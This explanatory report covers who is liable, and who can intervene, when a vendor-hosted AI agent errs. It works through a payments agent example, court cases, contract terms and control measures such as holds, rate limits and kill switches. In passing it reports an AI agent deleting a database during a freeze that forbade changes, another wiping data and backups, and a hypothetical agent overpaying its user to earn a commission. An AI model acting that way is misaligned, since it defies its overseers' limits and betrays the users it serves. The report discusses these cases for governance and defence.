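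Reed and colleagues consider a version of this argument in which people are responsible for an AI system because they chose it to do the work, as they might choose a human agent or a machine. They reply that the law does not make anyone absolutely responsible for an agent's actions or a machine's failure, and that responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. The finance manager's company gains little from this reply, because wrong bank details are among the most foreseeable risks in paying suppliers.

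Data protection authorities have been strict about who is answerable for automated actions. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

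The argument from choice gives the company a convincing reason to pay its suppliers, but a much weaker reason to discipline the manager, who probably did not choose the vendor, negotiate the contract or design the approval screen.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

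Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. In February 2024, it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

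*Legal liability for AI-driven decisions*, by the law firm HFW, explains that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a business serving a consumer, and that the chatbot was simply part of its website. An American appeals court reasoned similarly in 1972, when it held an insurer responsible for the actions of its computer.

HFW also finds the result consistent with a 2020 European Parliament resolution, under which the business operating an AI system should be liable at first because it benefits from the system and controls its risks. A customer of a vendor-hosted service benefits from the system but may have little control over it. A court could still hold the customer liable, since Air Canada lost without anyone examining whether its staff could have corrected the chatbot.

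*Moffatt* is a small case and does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not consider whether an outside vendor was responsible, so the decision is no guide to how an airline and its supplier should share such a loss. Also, no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The case still illustrates how a court is likely to treat the person harmed, by letting them claim from the business they dealt with and leaving that business to pursue its vendor.

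A company that can reverse an automated action can become liable for doing so. In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2*, a fault cut off Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, from outside market data, and automated software then made 13 trades at prices far from the market's. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2, the trader that had profited from them, sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld a ruling that the reversal broke Quoine's contract, which described completed trades as irreversible. A vendor's lawyers might therefore hesitate to let support staff undo a customer's transactions, even obvious mistakes.

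### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California could make a vendor directly liable to the people its software affects. Workday sells hosted staff-management software, including tools that help employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

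Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. But federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its "agent", meaning a person or company acting on its behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on that theory. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional role, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The supplier of an ordinary spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet does not take part in the decision. Lin dismissed the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

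In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the additions to the lawsuit. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

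Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated against anyone.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to undo that approval and to refuse nationwide classes for the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

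Like SafeRent, Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions". It argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

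That comparison is a fair criticism of the applicants' statements, because a rejection does not show whether software caused it. But applicants cannot see which features an employer uses or what score they received. Workday and its customers hold most of that evidence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

A win for Mobley would not free employers from liability, because the agent theory makes the vendor an additional defendant. It might also lead vendors to add approval screens, whether or not the approver can do much with them, because a vendor's best defence is that the customer made the decision. The discrimination laws do not cover misdirected payments, so the finance manager's suppliers would need a different legal basis to sue the vendor.

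### What agency law implies for AI agents

*Mobley* treats the vendor, a company, as an agent, but not the software itself. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), by business law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl, argues that the law should keep that distinction.

In law, agency is a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's authority includes steps that the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. If a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., the assistant can probably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one. When the agent acts within that authority, the principal must repay what the agent spent and cover any legal costs that result.

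Under these rules, the finance manager is the company's agent, but the payment software is not. A supplier's contract is with the company, so the supplier would normally sue the company, not the manager, for the missing money. The company can separately discipline the manager.

Desai and Riedl oppose treating software as a legal agent, mainly because it cannot consent to the relationship and does not fear being sued or losing its pay, as the law relies on human agents to do. Treating software as a legal person could also weaken accountability, as Air Canada's defence showed. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, and hold the companies behind AI agents responsible for their products.

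One of those problems is divided loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests first. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a record player for less than $450. The AI agent pays $350 for a model that another shop sells for $300, because its maker earns a commission from the more expensive shop. It has followed the instruction but has not served the user's interests. Desai and Riedl point out that OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 ranked the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's. In the legal sense, an AI agent built that way would serve the company deploying it rather than the user.

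In the case of the finance manager's batch, it is unclear who the payments agent was working for. The vendor writes the agent's core instructions and could, for example, have told it to finish a batch before accepting new commands. If so, a delay in stopping would result from the vendor's choice, and it would be harder to blame the manager for it.

Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic that existing commercial systems will contain agents' mistakes. In one of their examples, an agent tries to buy a rare book priced at $24 million, and the user's credit card company declines the purchase. Cardholders can also dispute a charge afterwards. These safeguards suit consumer purchases but help much less with supplier payments. Each $2,000 payment would look normal to a bank, and a company cannot dispute a FedNow payment the way it can dispute a card purchase.

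Desai and Riedl suggest that product liability, the law on defective products, may fit better than agency law when an AI agent harms a third party, but they acknowledge doubts about how well it works for software. It would probably not help unpaid suppliers in the UK because, as HFW notes, product liability law there does not apply in commercial contexts or cover purely financial losses.

### Two proposals for sharing responsibility

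Reed and colleagues would keep the user, here the finance manager's company, primarily responsible to a regulator. They would then assign further responsibility to model developers and the firms that adapt the models, according to each one's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They object that the present system makes users liable for risks "they cannot understand or control".

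In the payments case, the vendor designed the approval screen and controlled whether a payment could be stopped, so it would bear part of the responsibility. The company that supplied the model might bear none if the model had only copied a wrong account number from the customer's records. Reed and colleagues do not say how much weight each factor should have, and two regulators could reasonably divide responsibility for the same case differently.

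One proposed standard is that the AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation, on the grounds that users already accept that an employee might go rogue and would accept the same risk from an agent. This is a sensible test for a single decision, but it doesn't account for speed. A clerk working from the same altered records might also have used the wrong accounts. But at 40 payments an hour, the clerk would have sent four payments in the six minutes before the stop took effect, while the agent sent 720.

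A company that monitors its AI system carefully also creates evidence that it knew about a problem. Reed and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to prefer ignorance. Sharing responsibility could reduce that incentive for the customer, but it could also create the same incentive for the vendor.

Microsoft helped to fund the research. The proposal does not obviously favour the company, because it would give suppliers more duties than many have now, but suppliers would probably welcome keeping the user primarily responsible.

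In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) examine the same problem in hiring. They searched three academic databases for work on AI hiring, bias and accountability, and compared how the EU's AI Act, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act and New York City's Local Law 144 assign duties. They did not test any hiring software or interview employers, so the paper explains how responsibility can get lost but does not measure how often this happens.

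Their first finding is that checking each component separately can miss discrimination. American regulators often use the "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Suppose one vendor's résumé reader passes 90% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 89%. Another vendor's ranking tool then selects 50% of the remaining A applicants and 43% of the remaining B applicants, a ratio of 86%. Each tool passes the test, but together they select 45% of group A and 34.4% of group B, a ratio of 76%, which fails.

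Even if someone detects the problem, each company sees only its own part and may be unable to tell which component caused it. The party with the legal duty to fix the problem may also be unable to do so, because employers cannot alter a vendor's model and vendors cannot change how an employer has configured it. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that employers often have legal responsibility without technical control.

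Sharma and Molamohammadi's clearest example is New York's law, which requires employers to have hiring tools audited for bias each year. The law puts no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, so the figure does not mean that 95% broke it.

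They propose that contracts state who must correct each kind of fault, how quickly, and who pays. They also recommend that the parties log the software version and settings used for each decision. For the finance manager's company, such a log could show whether the wrong accounts came from its own supplier records or from the vendor's agent. Without one, the company might be unable to prove a claim against the vendor.

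### Liability caps, disclaimers and indemnities

Standard contracts leave most of a large loss with the customer because a liability cap limits the total one party can recover from the other. In 2025, the standard business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud generally set this cap at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Salesforce, which sells hosted business applications, used a similar cap.

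Suppose the finance manager's company pays its vendor $5,000 a month under such a contract. After a full year, it could normally recover at most $60,000 of its $150,000 loss. If the failure happened after three monthly payments, the limit would be $15,000, and the company would bear the other $135,000.

The company might not get even that much if the contract contains a disclaimer, a term by which the vendor refuses to promise a particular result. Under its 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic offered the service "as is" and did not promise accurate or error-free output. The customer was responsible for judging whether an output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it. A vendor with similar terms could reply that the finance manager did review the batch. These contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, so the company probably could not claim for losing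 a supplier.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered one to business customers, but mainly for claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property. This would help a company accused of publishing a copied image, but not one facing a claim from an unpaid supplier.

Broader evidence suggests that these terms are typical. Writing for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre in 2025, the lawyer Olga Mack cited figures from TermScout, a contract analysis company, showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability while only 38% capped the customer's. In a 2012 study of cloud contracts based on interviews with vendors, customers and advisers, W. Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden found that liability was among the terms customers most often tried to negotiate, and that large customers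 had the best chance of success. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agents to resist making promises about performance because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict.

Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. If one software fault cost each of 500 customers $150,000, the losses would total $75 million, while a year's fees from those customers would be only $30 million. A vendor with unlimited liability would have to charge much more or refuse to automate payments. But a cap based on fees doesn't reflect how much harm the software can do, so customers bear the most risk when a low-priced agent has access to a large bank account.

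It is unclear whether these terms would survive a legal challenge to an AI agent's decision. In April 2025, HFW wrote that courts had not yet tested clauses excluding liability for an AI system's defective decisions, but advised developers to include them anyway. The firm also expected customers to have trouble proving that an unexpected action was a breach of contract by the developer, because the system acts autonomously. It recommends that businesses using AI buy insurance. For the finance manager's company, a policy that covers misdirected payments could be worth more than a claim against the vendor, unless it excludes payments that an employee approved.

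## How can a customer gain the power to intervene, and at what cost?

If the finance manager's company wants to keep its payments agent without risking another $150,000, it can gain some control by limiting what the agent may do, delaying the payments it makes, keeping its own copies of data and negotiating with the vendor. The company has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers agents from outside vendors as well as those an organisation builds itself. IMDA advises customers to settle in the contract who is responsible for matters such as security and performance. It also advises them to check that the product offers enough control, for instance through access keys limited to certain tasks, a separate identity token for each agent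 and a log of every tool the agent uses. If those features are missing, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building one in-house or giving the agent a narrower job.

The cheapest option for the finance manager may be to limit the agent to preparing the batch, without permission to send it. Someone at the company would then upload the file to the bank's website, and the manager would release it there after seeing the account numbers. The agent would still do most of the work, but this arrangement would not suit a business that pays people throughout the day. If nobody checked the accounts before the upload, the bank might also send all 300 wrong payments at once.

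The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version distinguishes the duties of companies that provide a platform from those of companies that build systems or applications. That distinction is useful when the vendor has built its agent on somebody else's platform. But the guidance cannot force either company to add a stop button, and a small customer's only leverage may be to buy elsewhere.

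### Contract terms

The company could ask the vendor for a specific promise about each kind of control. The figures in this table are examples, and a vendor might refuse them or charge more.

| Control | Possible term | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The vendor halts a task within five minutes of a call from a named person, at any hour | The task may finish sooner |
| Reverse | The vendor restores data within four hours and loses at most the last 15 minutes of records | Restoring data does not recover money or emails |
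| Reroute | The vendor exports unfinished tasks, approvals and history on request, in a format other software can read | Another supplier's agent may handle them differently |
| Unwanted changes | The vendor gives the manager 60 days' notice of a new model and passes on notices from its own suppliers | A security fix or government order may not wait |

Even the five-minute promise would have been too slow for the payment run, which had only five minutes left when the manager decided to stop it.

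The penalty for breaking a promise also matters. If the vendor owes a credit of 10% of a $5,000 monthly fee for missing the four-hour restoration time, it loses $500, which gives it little reason to keep engineers on duty overnight. The company might learn more from the right to call the emergency number once a year during a harmless test run and time the response.

### Permissions and limits

If the company issues the agent's permissions, it can also withdraw them. It could give the agent its own account in the payment system, with the right to create payments but not to edit suppliers' bank details. It could also let the finance manager disable that account, so that the manager no longer has to find an administrator to stop the agent. None of this works if the vendor pays suppliers through its own bank, or if its product accepts only a broad permission shared by several tasks.

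Short-lived access tokens limit how long a withdrawn permission keeps working. With tokens that last two minutes, the agent could have sent at most 240 more payments after the manager's decision, for a total of 840, 210 of them wrong. But the agent would need five tokens for each ten-minute batch, and a failed renewal would interrupt a run that was otherwise working. Microsoft had similar reliability problems when it tried shorter token lifetimes.

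A rate limit can reduce the damage done before anyone notices a problem. If the payment system accepted only 40 payments a minute from the agent, the batch would take 30 minutes instead of 10, but stopping it after six minutes would leave 60 wrong payments instead of 180.

A spending limit helps only if the error would exceed it. The whole batch is worth $2.4 million, so a daily limit on total payments would have to be at least that high and would never have been reached. A daily limit of $20,000 per recipient would have worked much better if the wrong payments all went to the same account. At an average of $2,000 each, the tenth wrong payment would have reached the limit about 20 seconds into the run, and the 900 correct payments could have continued. A thief who knew about the limit could spread the money over many accounts. The company would also have to maintain exceptions for its largest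 suppliers.

The limit should be in software that the agent cannot change or persuade. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, recommends keeping such controls outside the agent's reasoning. An instruction such as "never pay a new account" is only part of the text the model reads, and the model may not follow it. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change. Payment software that blocks transfers to new accounts works however the model interprets its instructions.

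### A ten-minute hold before release

The company could also have the payment system hold each payment for ten minutes before sending it. The agent would still add two payments a second to the queue, but the first would not go out until the last one arrived. The table is again based on the manager needing two minutes to decide and the stop taking one minute to work.

| When someone notices the error, after the agent starts | Wrong payments sent without a hold | Wrong payments sent with a ten-minute hold |
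|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 180 | 0 |
| 7 minutes | 300 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 90 |
| 12 minutes | 300 | 150 |
| 17 minutes or later | 300 | 300 |

In the original example, someone noticed after three minutes. With a hold, no money would have left, and the company would have avoided the whole $150,000 loss.

The hold helps only if someone can find the error while the payments are waiting. If the company learns of the problem from a bank statement or a supplier's complaint, the hold only delays the wrong payments by ten minutes. No one can read 1,200 account numbers in ten minutes, so software would have to compare them with the accounts the company paid last time. The company could then send the 900 payments to familiar accounts immediately and hold the other 300 until somebody has phoned the suppliers.

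A badly designed hold could make fraud easier. If the software looks up each supplier's bank account only when it sends the payment, a thief has ten extra minutes to change the account number on record. The payment system should lock the number when the payment enters the queue, and the company should keep its list of familiar accounts where the agent cannot alter it.

The delay does little harm when suppliers expect payment within 30 days. It matters more if a supplier is waiting for the money before releasing a delivery, or if the batch misses the bank's daily deadline and arrives a day late. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each monthly batch, the review costs $10 a month, or $120 a year. A company whose agent pays people around the clock would need someone on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year, which would cost $525,600 at the same rate.

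Reviewers may also stop paying attention after months without an error. If the hold ends automatically, nobody can tell whether a reviewer checked the batch or was away. The company could require someone to release the payments, but then the payments would wait whenever that person was ill. As Baker McKenzie explains, version 1.5 of the Singapore framework suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a reviewer who releases every batch within five seconds is probably not checking it.

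A drill would provide better evidence. The company could put a few wrong accounts into a practice batch and time how long people take to notice them and stop the batch. Organisations seem to publish few such results. ERNW's measurements of how quickly Microsoft's services refuse a revoked token cover one technical step, while ISACA's poll recorded only how fast people believed they could halt a system.

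### Gateways and CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

The customer can run a gateway, software that passes on or refuses each request, between the agent and the payment system. The customer can then apply its own limits there and close the connection when something goes wrong. This works only if the vendor's product lets the customer route requests this way. Actions the agent takes inside the vendor's own system do not pass through the gateway.

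Customers can buy a gateway instead of building one. On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" for customers' agents. Two months earlier, a company representative had told SiliconANGLE that it did not have a kill switch for rogue agents.

CrowdStrike (2026) advertises that its product "terminates malicious agents in real time" and prevents them from running again. On the same web page, the company warns that it may discuss unreleased features and advises customers to base purchases on what is currently available. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) describes a narrower product at launch. It could block an agent's access to its AI model through a connected gateway, but controls for cloud systems, hosted applications and user identities were still in development. A buyer should assume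 the product has only the narrower capability until a test shows otherwise.

CrowdStrike's gateway sits between a customer's applications and the companies that provide their models. Customers have to direct traffic through the gateway and block other routes themselves, according to a company post reproduced in Releasebot's *CrowdStrike Release Notes* (2026). The gateway can limit requests and estimated spending on AI, and an administrator can switch between connected model providers without changing every application. These budgets cap the customer's AI bill but would not limit how much money an agent pays to suppliers.

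The Kill Switch would probably not have stopped the finance manager's batch. In a vendor-hosted application, the vendor connects to the model, so the request does not normally pass through the customer's gateway. Even if it did, the agent had already prepared the list of payments, and ordinary software might send the rest without calling the model again. The product is better suited to an agent that the customer runs itself and that needs the model to choose each step, such as a coding agent on an employee's laptop.

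With CrowdStrike's kill switch for AI agents, a person has to decide when to cut an agent off and when to restore its access (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*). This avoids automatic shutdowns caused by false alarms, but someone still needs time to notice a problem and decide. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik called such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", as quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). Kaushik also pointed out that how well it works depends on which systems it covers and whether an attacker has compromised the security software too. Other analysts expected its effectiveness to become clear only after extensive use.

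Buying a stop tool adds another vendor to the chain. CrowdStrike's gateway stores the customer's credentials for its model suppliers, and a gateway outage could cut off every application that uses it. The customer could let traffic bypass a failed gateway, but would then have no control over that traffic. CrowdStrike acknowledges in its post that every extra step adds time and another place where something can fail.

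The added time may be small. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* repeats CrowdStrike's claim that its checks for malicious prompts take under 100 milliseconds. If an agent makes one model request for each of 1,200 payments, one after another, and the gateway spends 100 milliseconds checking each request and another 100 checking each answer, the ten-minute batch would take 14 minutes. CrowdStrike includes the gateway in Falcon Guardian at no separate charge, but EconoTimes notes that the launch announcement did not give the product's price.

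### Backups, a second supplier and trained staff

A customer can rely on a backup to reverse a change independently only if neither the vendor nor its agent can delete the backup. The finance manager's company could export its ledger every hour to storage rented from a different provider, under a login the agent never receives. PocketOS lost its live database and recent backups to one command. With such a separate backup, it might have been able to restore that morning's records instead of a three-month-old copy.

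An exported file may still be hard to use. It could list every invoice but omit the approvals and links between records that the vendor's application needs. Staff could then look up the correct values but not restart the service. The company has to practise a full restoration to find out whether the file is sufficient. A second copy of suppliers' bank details also gives thieves another place to steal them from, so the company has to protect both copies.

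To reroute work, the company needs records of what has already happened and what remains to be done. An hourly export of unfinished payments, with the status of each, would let someone else continue without paying suppliers twice. EU law gives many customers a right to export their data when they leave a vendor, but a planned departure takes much too long to help in an emergency.

A second supplier is more expensive. Keeping another vendor ready at all times for the same $5,000 a month would cost $60,000 a year, so it would have to prevent a $150,000 loss every two and a half years to break even. An inactive account with occasional tests might cost less. Before paying for either, the company should check that the second vendor does not depend on the same model provider as the first.

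Manual work is a cheaper fallback for a small company if somebody still knows how to do it. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Singapore framework calls for organisations to preserve staff's basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks. A clerk could spend one hour each month processing 40 real payments by hand, which would keep the procedure familiar and reveal expired bank logins or missing instructions. The company would still not have enough people for a long outage, since the full batch takes 30 hours of work.

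### Fixed versions and self-hosting

A customer can reduce unwanted changes by asking the vendor to keep its agent on a fixed version of the model and to test each replacement on old invoices. According to Baker McKenzie, version 1.5 of the Singapore framework recommends managing changes carefully because a small modification can have larger effects elsewhere. The contract should also cover filters and the agent's instructions, and the customer still has to prepare for the model company to retire the fixed version.

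Self-hosting gives the customer more control over when software changes. The Pentagon's copy of Claude is an extreme example, since Anthropic could not alter it remotely. A customer that self-hosts also has to do the maintenance that a vendor would otherwise do.

Two rounds of security fixes in November 2026 show the work involved. On 17 November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes for a flaw in Java, which runs many business applications. The next day, the developers of nginx, a widely used web server, released fixes for five serious flaws. CrowdStrike's posts, reproduced by Releasebot, advised organisations to find every affected copy, including copies inside other companies' products. The organisations then had to install the update and restart the programs, because updating the files did not change software already running. Some nginx Plus versions had no fix, so their users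 had to move to another branch.

A company that runs its own payments agent would have to patch security flaws quickly, perhaps in the same week as its monthly batch of payments. If the company has only one engineer, the agent may remain vulnerable while that person is on holiday. Self-hosting is therefore a poor way for most small firms to gain the power to stop an agent.

### The case for leaving control with the vendor

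When the vendor runs the software, it can fix a flaw for every customer at once. In November, Microsoft patched its own servers to fix a flaw in Azure OpenAI that was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to CrowdStrike's post, customers did not have to do anything. If each customer could postpone such a fix until it had finished its own tests, the vendor might have to keep a vulnerable version running for weeks, and an attacker who broke into it might reach other customers' data.

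Vendors can also recognise misuse that no single customer can see. Suppose the same new bank account appears in the supplier records of 20 companies on one afternoon. Each company would see an ordinary change to a supplier's details, but the vendor could recognise the pattern as likely fraud. The vendor would need the power to halt those payments without waiting for 20 managers to agree.

A customer can also cause damage by stopping an agent. Subin reports that CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard described ending an agent's process as "very binary". If the process ends after the bank accepts a payment but before the ledger records it, the agent may pay the supplier again when restarted. Hemingway emphasises that the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to halt "in a safe state", because a sudden halt can create a new hazard.

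The customer can accept nearly all of this and still ask for more control. Pausing one company's payments does not prevent the vendor from repairing shared software. The vendor can make urgent fixes immediately and notify the manager afterwards, while giving advance notice of other changes. If either side suspects fraud, it could be allowed to stop a payment, but restarting the payment would require the customer's consent. The customer would have to tolerate some false alarms, but a delayed supplier payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one.

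This reply is convincing for the customer's own tasks but weaker for shared software. A vendor cannot reasonably maintain a separate version for each of 500 finance managers with different preferences. Customers who need that much control should expect to pay for a separate installation or run the software themselves.

The danger of half-finished work is also a good reason for the vendor to build a better stop button. When the manager presses it, the software could finish the current payment, record it in the ledger and leave the next one in the queue. At two payments a second, that should take about half a second. A customer with only a gateway or a revocable token cannot add this pause, because the vendor's software has to identify where one payment ends and the next begins.
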